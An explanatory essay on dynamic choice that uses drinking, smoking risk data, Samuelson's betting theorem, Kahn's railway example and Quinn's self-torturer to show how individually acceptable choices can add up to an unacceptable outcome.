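# How Individually Acceptable Choices Can Together Undermine a Lasting Value: Judging Sequences of Choice and Single Decisions

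## How can acceptable choices add up to an unacceptable result?

People look after their health, friendships and savings through thousands of separate choices over decades. Sometimes a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seemed to serve them well. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. Research on such problems in philosophy, psychology and economics has helped to explain self-destructive addiction and environmental destruction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007).

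Nora values her health. On Monday evening she drives to choir practice, a twenty-minute walk away, because it is raining. On Wednesday she stays up until two with an old friend who is in town. On Friday she has a third glass of wine because someone at the table is celebrating a promotion. She can defend each of these choices on its own. But after twenty-five years of such evenings, she has a damaged liver and a weak heart, a result she would never have agreed to, even though she cared about her health the whole time.

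Health is a standing value for Nora, meaning that she cares about it continuously, as most people also care about a friendship or financial security. (Someone whose concerns change so thoroughly that none of them lasts is a different case, and inconsistency over time may then be unavoidable.) A choice is permissible if it breaks no requirement of the standard in use, rational or moral, even if better options exist. Nora's third glass may be permissible without being the best thing she could do that evening. Single-choice evaluation means judging one step in a sequence by comparing the options open at that moment, such as having this glass or not having it tonight. Sequence evaluation means judging all the steps by what they amount to together. The two seem to give different verdicts in Nora's case, which is odd because the sequence consists only of its steps.

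### Why permissions do not combine

Part of the explanation is logical. Even if a and b are each permissible, it does not follow that doing both is permissible. Suppose Nora has 600 euros left after rent and bills. She may spend the money on a bicycle, and she may spend it on a flight to see her sister, but she may not do both because she can spend it only once. In a parallel example from the essay *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, Alice can afford a Prius and she can afford a Camry, but she cannot afford both.

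Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes the point precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard system, which starts from "acceptable worlds", the ways things could go in which everything obligatory happens. Something is obligatory if it holds in all of these worlds and permissible if it holds in at least one. Suppose there are only two acceptable worlds, one with the bicycle and no flight, the other with the flight and no bicycle. Each purchase is permissible because it occurs in an acceptable world, but buying both is not, because no acceptable world contains both. Obligations do combine, since if a and b each hold in every acceptable world, so does "a and b".

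The usual view is that obligations combine, but some philosophers reject it. A person who promises Jones a meeting, and promises Smith not to meet Jones, seems to have two obligations, and if these combine, the person is obliged to do the impossible. Bernard Williams accepted that such conflicts happen and gave up the combining rule. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, finds this too crude and makes the rule conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can". *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* contains a defence of the rule for obligations that already take every relevant moral consideration into account. The argument is that whoever fails to do "a and b" has failed to do a or failed to do b, and either failure is wrong. Both sides can accept that permissions do not combine.

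Nora's evenings have the same structure as the 600 euros, with more items. Suppose a year is acceptable for her liver if she drinks on at most 100 evenings. Any evening could be one of those 100, so drinking is permissible on any one of the 365 evenings, but drinking on all of them is not. Her health requires at least 265 evenings without a drink, but it doesn't matter which ones.

Money is an easy case, though, because the permission lapses. Once Nora has bought the bicycle, the flight is no longer permissible, and her bank balance shows it. Similarly, a 101st evening of drinking would be impermissible after a hundred that year, if she keeps count and the limit really is a hundred. So the failure of permissions to combine explains how a list of permissions drawn up in advance can mislead, but not how every step could be acceptable when she takes it, given all the earlier steps. There is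 a short argument that this cannot happen.

### The sum-of-steps argument

Let V(k) stand for how good things are for Nora, all told, if she takes k steps and then stops. V(0) is her situation with no steps at all. "All told" covers the pleasure of the evenings as well as the damage, including damage that appears years later. The change that step k makes is V(k) − V(k−1). When one adds up these changes from the first step to the nth, the terms in the middle cancel:

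V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)]

If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative, because numbers that are zero or more cannot add up to less than zero. So a bad total implies at least one bad step. If the total loss is L, some step loses at least L/n.

Suppose each evening of drinking brings Nora one unit of pleasure, and k evenings together do k²/200 units of harm, so each evening adds more harm than the last. The total value of k evenings is then V(k) = k − k²/200, which rises to 50 after 100 evenings, returns to zero after 200, and falls to −150 after 300. Each of the first 100 evenings improves her life. The 101st makes it worse by 0.005 of a unit, and each later one does slightly more damage than the one before. The evenings therefore start making her life worse long before the total value drops below zero, and the first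 one that does so is very hard to tell from a harmless one.

All of this requires a V that assigns one number to each stopping point, on a single scale that stays fixed while she chooses. Economists and philosophers call such a number a utility. It is higher for outcomes a person prefers, and it need not measure pleasure.

Not every set of preferences allows such scores. The preferences must be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Numbers are always ordered this way (5 exceeds 3 and 3 exceeds 1, so 5 exceeds 1), so they can't represent preferences that aren't transitive. The person must also be able to compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or considering them equally good.

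Where outcomes are uncertain, the usual measure of a choice is its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a simple case. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which causes 25 more factory-farmed chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, although most purchases change nothing. An evening that will very probably do Nora no harm can also have an expected harm, and the sum-of-steps argument also holds if V is an expected utility. Orthodox choice theory is the view that a rational agent ranks all options consistently and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

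If Nora's ruin is real, and each step looked acceptable when she took it, we must give up at least one of five assumptions.

1. Nora overlooks the harm of a step, or the harm falls later than her reckoning reaches. V exists and some steps lower it, but what she weighs on the evening is the wine against tomorrow's headache.

2. Permission tolerates small losses. Nora may see perfectly well that a step makes things slightly worse and still break no requirement, if a good-enough choice is all that her standard requires. Take the numbers above and a standard that permits any loss smaller than one unit. It permits every step from the 101st to the 200th, and those hundred steps together use up the whole 50 units that she had gained. Orthodox choice theory closes this route, because it permits only the best option, or one of several that tie for best.

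3. Preferences run in a loop, so no such V exists. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Jay, who has three job offers: A is very stimulating and badly paid, B is middling on both counts, and C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each comparison the difference in pay is too small to outweigh the more stimulating work. Between A and C the difference in pay is large, and there he prefers C. A utility for Jay would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. Preferences of this kind are cyclic. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who accepts money for increases in electric current too small to feel and can end in agony, has them too.

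4. Some comparisons have no answer. Preferences are incomplete when, for some pair, neither option is preferred and the two are not equally good. If an evening with an old friend and a slightly healthier heart are such a pair, the step is neither a gain nor a loss nor a tie, and there is no number to write in its bracket.

5. The ranking changes over time. Present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, can have this effect: in the morning Nora prefers a sober evening, and at nine o'clock she prefers the glass. Write V₁ for her ranking at the first step, V₂ for her ranking at the second, and so on. Each step may be an improvement by the ranking she has when she takes it. But V₁(1) and V₂(1) need not be the same number, so the middle terms no longer cancel, and a row of gains is compatible with a loss by any one of the rankings.

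What to conclude about Nora depends on which of these explanations applies, and in a real life several may apply at once. If she overlooked harm, she misjudged particular evenings, and she could have seen where to stop by assessing each evening more accurately. If her standard tolerates small losses, she may have judged every evening correctly by that standard, and the fault lies in the standard for permitting those losses. Loops, missing comparisons and shifting rankings are harder to deal with, because they leave no single scale on which anyone could identify the bad step. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, finds something strange in the idea that individually harmless acts could together cause a grave harm. The sum-of-steps argument explains much of that strangeness, but it does not apply where V does not exist.

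### One chooser and many

A bad result can also come from choices that many people make separately. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn gives the example of Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s, the passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weathers. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or air when they could and took the train when conditions were difficult. The line did not earn enough to continue. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), it closed in May 1959, which dismayed the commuters whose choices had led to the closure.

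Kahn attributed the problem to a mismatch of scale, because each traveller decided about one trip while the railway had to make one large, long-term decision about the whole service. If a hundred consumers each choose x, their choices add up to a larger decision, X, which those same consumers might have rejected if anyone had asked them to vote on it. As a test, Kahn proposed asking each traveller how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceeded what travellers actually paid. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, although no one decided to destroy half the marshes.

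These cases resemble Nora's, but no single traveller at Ithaca could have saved the line by taking the train more often, and most of whatever harm a car trip did to the railway fell on other people. Nora controls the total because she takes every step herself, and the harm is to her own liver.

Kagan's butcher example illustrates how an excuse that is sound for each member of a crowd can fail to cover one person's series of purchases. If 67 people buy one chicken each, the butcher orders two crates. No customer would have changed the order by abstaining, since 66 sales also lead to two crates. If one person buys all 67, skipping any single purchase would still have changed nothing, but that person could have stopped at 49, and the butcher would have ordered one less crate of chickens.

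The remedies differ as well. According to the Living Economics summary of Kahn's essay, the problem is that markets package decisions in small units. Only a government can offer voters the large decision, and governments often fail to offer the right one. Nora can ask herself Kahn's question by considering how many evenings a year she would pledge to be healthy at sixty. If the answer is more than she gives up now, she can act on it without a government or anyone else's agreement.

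## When does counting each step's harm correctly solve the problem?

Suppose Nora knew the exact harm of every drink and weighed it honestly against the pleasure of the evening. Whether this would save her health depends on whether each drink does more harm than the last, the same amount, or less.

### A fixed share of what is left

A standard might permit any step that removes no more than 0.5 percent of a person's remaining health. If each step removes the full 0.5 percent, 99.5 percent of the original health remains after one step, about 99 percent (0.995 × 0.995) after two, and a fraction of 0.995ⁿ after n steps, which is about 16 percent after 365.

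As with the earlier standard that tolerated small losses, the fault is in the standard, not in Nora's measurements. But this standard also compares each loss with a level that earlier losses have already lowered. Measured against her original health, the first step reduces her health by 0.5 percentage points and the 365th by only 0.08, so the steps look smaller as her condition gets worse. A stricter tolerance only delays the result. At 0.1 percent per step, she has lost half her health after 693 steps.

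Orthodox choice theory has no such tolerance, since it permits a step only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. Suppose full health is worth 1,000 units to Nora and each drink brings her 2. The first drink takes away 5 units, so she should refuse it. But after 183 drinks she has less than 400 units left and the next drink takes away slightly less than 2, so by the same rule she should take it. Nora therefore protects her health by weighing each drink this way only if she does so from the start.

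That example assumes that losing another half a percent matters less to someone who is already ill, but often it matters more. Further kidney damage, for instance, is worse for a person with only one working kidney.

### Damage that grows with each step

Counting each step's harm works well when each step does more harm than the one before. In the earlier example, each of Nora's evenings of drinking adds more harm than the last, so she doesn't need to consider all twenty-five years. She can weigh just the next evening and stop the first time one isn't worth its harm, because no later evening will be worth it either.

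A threshold is the extreme case, where no step does any harm until one step does all of it. If Nora knows where the threshold is, she stops one step short, but usually she doesn't know. Suppose her liver will fail on one of the next 1,000 evenings of drinking, each equally likely, and that the failure would do 600 units of harm and end her drinking. Each evening gives her 1 unit of pleasure. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the failure, so its expected harm is 0.6 units and she should drink. After 400 harmless evenings, the failure must fall on one of the remaining 600, so the next evening's expected harm is 600/600, or 1 unit, which equals the pleasure. After 900 harmless evenings, the expected harm of the next one is 6 units.

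So she should stop after 400 evenings, even though nothing has gone wrong. She could easily mistake those harmless evenings for proof that drinking does not hurt her.

### The same small risk every day

Some risks stay the same however often a person has taken them. Suppose a daily habit carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a grave illness. The chance of escaping it for 7,300 days, or twenty years, is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 7,300 times, which is about 48 percent. The chance of falling ill is therefore about 52 percent. (Adding up the daily chances would give 73 percent, which is too high because it includes days on which she would already be ill.)

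Suppose the habit gives her 1 unit of pleasure a day, even after she falls ill, and the illness brings a loss of L. A single day is worth it if 1 is greater than L/10,000, which means L is below 10,000. The whole twenty years are worth it if 7,300 is greater than 0.518 × L, which means L is below about 14,100. The table gives the expected gain or loss for three values of L.

| Loss from the illness | One day | 7,300 days | 7,300 days, if the pleasure ends with the illness |
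|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +0.5 | +4,710 | +2,590 |
| 12,000 | −0.2 | +1,080 | −1,040 |
| 20,000 | −1 | −3,060 | −5,180 |

With a loss of 5,000, the habit passes both tests, and with a loss of 20,000 it fails both. Between 10,000 and about 14,100, the first day fails but the habit as a whole passes, because the illness can strike only once. After Nora falls ill, she has nothing more to lose from the habit, so each remaining day adds a unit of pleasure with no further loss. The last column excludes those days. The total is then the value of one day multiplied by the number of days she can expect to begin in good health, about 5,180, so the two tests always agree.

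Nora's predicament would be the opposite case, in which each day passes and the whole fails, but no value of L produces it. The whole fails only when L is above 14,100, and then a single day brings more than 1.4 units of expected harm for 1 unit of pleasure, so the day fails too. If she weighs outcomes by their probability and thinks twenty years of the habit are not worth a 52 percent chance of this illness, then the first day was not worth its risk either. It seemed worthwhile because a chance of 1 in 10,000 is hard to tell from none.

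### Samuelson's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson proved a general result about repeated risks in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win 200 dollars or lose 100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars. He would need to win only 34 of them to come out ahead, and his chance of losing money is less than 1 in 2,000.

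Samuelson nevertheless thought the colleague was making a mistake. His theorem concerns a person for whom, at every level of wealth within some range, taking the bet gives a lower expected utility than declining it. For such a person, no sequence of independent bets that stays within the range can be worth taking. The proof works backwards from the last bet. After 99 bets, whatever he has won or lost, he would do better to decline the last one, so 100 bets are worse than 99. In the same way, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The high probability of a gain doesn't make the sequence worth taking, because expected utility also includes the rare losses, which can reach 10,000 dollars.

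The condition "at every level of wealth" is essential. Samuelson warned in his last footnote that someone who would take the single bet if he were richer may accept a long sequence of such bets. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies people who mind a given risk less as their wealth grows. So the colleague was inconsistent only if he would also have refused the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the sequence.

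The gap between 10,000 and 14,100 has the same explanation, except that health takes the place of wealth. A day of the habit is a bad bet for Nora while she is well and a good one once she is ill, so the theorem's condition does not hold.

The theorem also holds in reverse, as Samuelson noted for bets that are small enough. If a day's risk is worth taking whatever state Nora is in, sick or well, then any number of such days is worth taking too, so she cannot consistently approve of every day and reject the twenty years.

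Samuelson also examined an alternative to expected utility, which is to choose whatever will more probably leave you better off. Following this rule can lead someone to the same outcome as Nora. Suppose the illness means a loss of 20,000. On any single day, the habit leaves her better off with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000, so under the rule she should indulge it. Over twenty years, she will more probably fall ill and end up worse off, so under the same rule she should reject those days taken together. Samuelson showed that the rule can produce cyclic preferences. It also doesn't account for the size of a loss, and knowing that a day will almost certainly be fine doesn't settle whether it is worth the risk.

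He also argues in the paper that an insurance company's owners are protected by dividing the risk among more people. Insuring more ships does not protect them by itself, because doubling the number of ships also doubles the largest possible loss. For the same reason, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of 2 dollars against 1 instead of 100 full-sized bets. Nora's evenings are more like the full-sized bets, since each one adds a risk to the same body and nobody else can take on a share of her illness.

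### What a cigarette costs

Smoking offers some of the best evidence on how harm builds up over many small choices. A cigarette shortens life by about 20 minutes on average, according to University College London research announced in the UK government's *Quit for a week and save a day, say health experts* (2024). Howard, reporting for CNN, gave the figures as 17 minutes for men and 22 for women, after adjustment for socioeconomic status and other factors. Earlier estimates were lower. Gizmodo's *Each Cigarette Costs You 20 Minutes of Life, New Study Warns* mentions a 2000 estimate of 11 minutes, based on data from men only. A 1980 answer in the UK Parliament's *Smoking premature death* put the loss at five and a half minutes.

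These numbers come from dividing the life that smokers lose by the number of cigarettes they smoke, not from measuring the effect of one cigarette. According to Gizmodo, the newer research found that people who never stopped smoking lost about 10 to 11 years. At 20 minutes each, ten and a half years corresponds to about 276,000 cigarettes, or fifteen a day for fifty years. The estimates used different data, and the average also goes up if people smoke fewer cigarettes without losing proportionately fewer years, so the increase since 1980 does not show that a cigarette has become almost four times as deadly.

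Smoking less does not reduce the risk of heart disease in proportion. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*, pooled 141 cohort studies, which record people's habits and then follow them to see who falls ill. If harm were proportional to dose, someone who smokes one cigarette a day would have about 5 percent of the extra risk of someone who smokes twenty. For coronary heart disease, the figure was 46 percent in men and 31 percent in women. Men who smoked one cigarette a day had 1.48 times the risk of men who had never smoked, and men who smoked twenty had 2.04 times the risk. For lung cancer, by contrast, people in one of the cohorts who smoked one to four cigarettes a day had only about 6 percent of the extra risk of heavy smokers.

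Many of these studies recorded smoking in bands, such as one to five a day, so the estimate for exactly one cigarette comes from a fitted curve. *Association between cigarette smoking status, intensity, and cessation duration* (Tasdighi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covered 323,826 adults in 22 cohorts and separately analyzed the 1,423 who reported smoking one cigarette a day or less. Their risk of coronary heart disease was 1.48 times that of people who had never smoked, compared with 2.18 times for those who smoked 16 to 20 a day. The lightest smokers therefore had about 41 percent of the heavier smokers' extra risk, which fits the earlier result. But the cohorts relied on what people reported at the start, and some who reported one cigarette a day may have smoked more before or afterwards.

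When harm rises steeply at first and then more slowly, someone who judges one step at a time can go wrong. Suppose a man smokes twenty cigarettes a day, each gives him 1 unit of pleasure, and together they do 30 units of harm. The first accounts for 46 percent of this harm, or 13.8 units, and the other nineteen share the remaining 16.2 equally, at about 0.85 each. If he cuts down from twenty to nineteen, he loses 1 unit of pleasure and avoids only about 0.85 units of harm, so he is worse off. The same is true of every further cut except the last. But quitting altogether would leave him 10 units better off.

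The smoker has counted the harm of each cigarette correctly, but he compares options that are too close together. He could still find the right answer in a single choice by comparing twenty cigarettes a day with none. Hackshaw and colleagues describe studies from Denmark, Norway and South Korea of people who cut down. In one, heavy smokers who at least halved their consumption had no clear reduction in heart disease risk after 14 years, while those who quit had a risk a third lower. Lung cancer risk did fall by more than half in the group that cut down.

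Averages also conceal how the harm falls on different people. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that the average loss of at least a decade combines no loss for smokers whom tobacco does not kill with a loss of much more than a decade for those it does. Tobacco eventually kills at least half of those who continue to smoke. So the 20 minutes are closer to the average loss in a lottery than to a fixed loss for every smoker. Orthodox theory uses a figure of this kind, but what matters for a particular smoker is his own expected loss, which a population average does not reveal.

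The harm also depends on what the smoker does afterwards, which the average does not reflect. According to the same review, smokers who quit before 40 avoid more than 90 percent of the extra risk faced by those who continue. Tasdighi and colleagues measured total exposure in pack-years, each equal to smoking twenty cigarettes a day for a year. Former smokers with up to five pack-years had no statistically significant increase in any of nine outcomes, including death from any cause. Five pack-years are 36,500 cigarettes, which at 20 minutes each would shorten a person's life by almost 17 months. The result does not prove that those cigarettes were harmless, and many people in the group had smoked far fewer. But it is a good reason not to apply an average from lifelong smokers to a cigarette smoked by someone who will soon quit.

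### Two hypotheses about smoking

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking to argue that orthodox theory goes wrong even when the smoker knows all the risks. Their smoker thinks that the pleasures of smoking, however often repeated, do not make up for disease and early death, but always prefers to smoke the next cigarette.

They describe two ways smoking might cause cancer, without claiming that either is scientifically accurate. On the incremental hypothesis, each cigarette slightly damages the lungs, and enough of them will almost certainly lead to cancer, although no single cigarette makes the difference. On the stochastic hypothesis, each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing a harmful mutation, like the daily risk of 1 in 10,000.

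Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that orthodox theory might be able to handle the incremental hypothesis. The smoker would have a tipping point, which could come after any number of cigarettes, beyond which the damage from another cigarette outweighs the pleasure. They think there can be no tipping point on the stochastic hypothesis. If the pleasure of a cigarette stays the same and the smoker's preferences are stable, every cigarette involves the same trade-off. Orthodox theory then seems to permit only always smoking or never smoking.

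They find this hard to believe, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid endangering her life unduly seems perfectly rational. They add that the theory would also allow a parent to skip the child's car seat on a short trip only if he would skip it on every similar trip, and a driver who is late for a meeting to speed a little only if she would always do so in similar cases.

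The two hypotheses differ less than they appear to. Gradual damage produces a tipping point only if later cigarettes do more harm, or give less pleasure, than earlier ones. If harm and pleasure were the same for every cigarette, the incremental hypothesis would also lead to either always smoking or never smoking. A tipping point depends on whether the balance of harm and pleasure changes from one cigarette to the next, not on whether the harm comes as damage or as risk.

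In real life, the balance of benefit and harm changes from one choice to the next, and pointing this out is the easiest reply for a defender of orthodox theory. Suppose each cigarette carries an expected harm of 1.2 units, the first brings 3 units of pleasure, and each later one brings 1 percent less than the one before. Then only the first 92 are worth smoking. Or suppose the pleasure of a cigarette varies evenly between 0 and 2 units across occasions. Then two in five are worth smoking, and the smoker should smoke only on those occasions. Trips with a child and drives to a meeting differ in similar ways.

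Even if the pleasure never changes, "always or never" is not quite right. Suppose that Nora notices at once the illness that takes away 12,000 units, and that she enjoys her habit as much as before. Once ill, she can continue the habit for her remaining days without further harm. With m days left, the net loss from falling ill is therefore about 12,000 − m, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is worth taking for a unit of pleasure as long as m is more than about 2,000. Her best plan is to keep up the habit until about 2,000 days remain and then stop if she is still healthy. But this plan depends on the odd advantage of falling ill early, and it is not the moderation that Tenenbaum and Raffman have in mind.

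They could answer that they stipulated a constant pleasure, and that smoking a few cigarettes still seems rational under that stipulation. The orthodox reply must then be that smoking a few is a mistake, but a very small one. The blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) in effect applies the sum-of-steps argument to Quinn's case: if 100 equal increases in pain are together not worth the money, none of them is. For a smoker who would lose 20,000 units by falling ill, each cigarette brings an expected loss of 2 units and a gain of 1. Ten cigarettes leave her about 10 units worse off, whereas smoking one a day for twenty years leaves her about 3,060 worse off. On this scale, a loss of 10 units is easy to mistake for no loss.

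This reply explains why the few cigarettes seem acceptable, but not why Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker would say she stops, which is that she does not want her total risk to become too high. A hundred cigarettes at 1 in 10,000 each give her a risk of about 1 percent, and she may be content with that but find 52 percent intolerable. Expected utility theory does not allow this attitude if the loss and the pleasures stay fixed, because raising the risk of illness from 1 percent to 1.01 percent counts exactly as much as raising it from 0 to 0.01 percent. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the puzzle really comes from the tension between her attitude to each risk and her attitude to the total.

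If we relaxed the orthodox standard to permit her the few cigarettes because the loss is so small, we would also have to permit the next one, because the trade is exactly the same. She would need a different reason to stop.

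## What if no single step makes a noticeable difference?

In the examples so far, every drink or cigarette did some harm, even if Nora failed to notice it. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a case in which the individual steps seem to do no harm. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one to the next that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may try out all the settings, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He can then leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never go back.

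Settings that are far apart do feel different, and the highest ones cause agony. If he advances every week, he reaches setting 1,000 after about nineteen years. He then has $10 million and would gladly give it up to be back at 0. Yet every week he has what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to advance, since it brings him more money and, as far as he can tell, no more discomfort.

### How the loop arises

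The man prefers stopping at setting 1 to stopping at 0, because the two feel the same and setting 1 pays $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0, because he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. He would then prefer 3 to 0, and after 999 such inferences, 1,000 to 0. In fact he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a loop of 1,001 settings, and wherever he stops, there is another setting he would rather have.

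Three claims therefore conflict, although each seems true:

- It is rational to prefer the next setting, wherever the dial now stands.
- It is rational to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000.
- Rational preferences are transitive.

Quinn did not think we could dismiss the man as irrational merely because his preferences are not transitive. Those preferences seem natural for anyone who cares about both money and comfort. As Tenenbaum and Raffman point out, most people prefer more money to less, and most would refuse to undergo a long period of torture for any amount of money.

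Quinn also thought that most of us resemble the self-torturer. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes two more connections he drew, between puffs of smoke and lung cancer, and between pleasant idle moments and wasted lives. White (2017) makes the same point about doughnuts. Eating today's doughnut has a definite benefit and does no harm worth mentioning. A great many doughnuts may not be worth eating, but this doesn't seem to contradict his conclusion about today's.

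Under orthodox theory, the man's preferences are irrational and he should reconsider them. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) make this point in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, correcting Quinn's belief that the theory requires the man to keep advancing. But advising him to reconsider is of little use unless someone can explain what is wrong with his preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman call it "obstinate" to reply only that the preferences violate transitivity.

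### The money pump

Orthodox theorists have a general argument against cyclic preferences, called the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of such preferences. A woman can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, so in both cases she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

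Suppose she has the cup with one lump. A trader offers her a cup with three lumps for it, then one with two lumps for the three, and she accepts both trades. He then offers to return the original cup in exchange for the two-lump cup and a few cents. She prefers one lump to two, so she pays. She now has the cup she started with and less money, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can see that accepting two lumps would lead her to pay for one. She would rather have three lumps than pay for one, so she refuses the second trade and loses nothing.

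Gustafsson has another version that works even against someone with foresight. The trader announces three offers, and trading ends as soon as she accepts one. She can first pay a few cents to keep her one-lump cup, then exchange it for two lumps, then exchange it for three. She reasons backwards from the end. She would accept the last offer if she reached it, because she prefers three lumps to one. So the middle offer is a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between paying for one lump and ending up with two, so she pays. She could have kept the same cup for nothing by refusing every offer.

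Gustafsson criticizes the structure of her preferences, not her decision to pay, which makes sense given those preferences. The argument relies on the premise that she should consider only the outcomes still open to her, and philosophers who think a person can rationally stick to a plan reject that premise. It also doesn't show which of the three preferences she should give up.

The self-torturer could even act as his own money pump. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who advances to the last setting, pays back all the money to return to 0, and is then ready to start again. They think it is hard to deny that this would be irrational, even if cyclic preferences are sometimes rational. Duncan MacIntosh asks why it must be irrational for an agent to follow such preferences to an outcome she would gladly undo. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a self-torturer who could pick any setting would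 never pick the highest. Most participants in this debate agree that he should stop before the top, but they disagree about whether he must also change one of his preferences.

### Do neighbouring settings feel the same?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this reply with a modified experiment. During a trial period, the self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then sees a record of how often he used each description at each setting. Because the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, the frequencies must change somewhere between them. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent, and at the next setting 96 percent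 and 4 percent.

He should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, even though he can't feel the difference when he compares the two. If the frequencies shift this way at every setting, his expected pain rises with every advance, and at some point another $10,000 no longer makes up for the added pain.

A shift of 0.3 percentage points matters because the man will wear the device for a very long time. If the frequencies reflect how he would feel over the next forty years, the advance would replace slight pain with moderate pain for 0.3 percent of that time, or about 44 days. Many people would accept that for $10,000, but the added pain would still be a real harm.

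Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the frequencies measure what he cares about. He may care only about how he feels now, and the words he would use on other occasions don't show that he feels any difference now. But they also assume that he prefers setting 0 to a long period at a high setting. Someone with that preference cares about how he will feel over many years, and the frequencies are evidence of that.

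Voorhoeve and Binmore go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If setting 0 causes no discomfort and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1 causes no discomfort, nor does setting 2, and so on up to 1,000, which is supposed to be agony. The reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap (the sorites). One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so it seems that no amount of sand could be a heap.

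They also explain how two settings could seem the same in a direct comparison and still differ. How much a current hurts may depend on the current that came before it. Suppose that when the man goes straight from 0 to 750, he reports "great pain" 51 percent of the time and "very great pain" 49 percent. When he goes straight from 0 to 751, the percentages are reversed. But when he switches back and forth between 750 and 751, he gives each description half the time at both settings, so he would miss the difference if he compared them only this way.

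Richard Chappell's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) similarly distinguishes between two experiences that a person can't tell apart and two that really feel the same. The self-torturer might detect a difference indirectly. If he can tell setting 3 from setting 1 but not from setting 2, then settings 1 and 2 must feel different. In a comment on the post, Joe Rachiele objects that Quinn rules this out, since Quinn's self-torturer can't distinguish 0 from 1 even by comparing both with 500, and Quinn could always make the increments smaller.

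However small the increments are, indirect comparison can't fail everywhere on the dial. If it did, the man couldn't tell 1 from 0. He then couldn't tell 2 from 0 either, because if he could, comparing each setting with 0 would distinguish 1 from 2. By the same reasoning he couldn't tell 3 from 0, and eventually he couldn't tell 1,000 from 0, but he can. So some neighbouring settings must differ in a way that he could discover, and the puzzle can't depend on a thousand steps that make no difference at all.

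### Small increases in pain

Another answer, from Tenenbaum and Raffman, is that the steps need not be imperceptible. In their version, the self-torturer receives $100,000 for each advance. It seems rational both to accept a slight increase in pain for that much money and to prefer poverty to constant agony. The same loop then arises, even though the self-torturer can feel each increase in pain.

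The orthodox reply is that the money eventually stops being worth the pain. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this to how economists determine the best level of pollution. Some pollution is worth allowing for the benefits that come with it, but beyond a certain point the next unit does more harm than good. The self-torturer also has a best setting, because each extra $10,000 matters less to him as he gets richer.

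Suppose each advance adds 1 unit of pain and the kth payment is worth 100/k units, so the first is worth 100, the second 50, and the third about 33. The 100th payment is worth exactly 1 unit and the 101st slightly less, so he gains nothing by going beyond setting 100.

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 519 | 100 | +419 |
| 101 | 520 | 101 | +419 (lower by 0.01) |
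| 150 | 559 | 150 | +409 |
| 1,000 | 749 | 1,000 | −251 |

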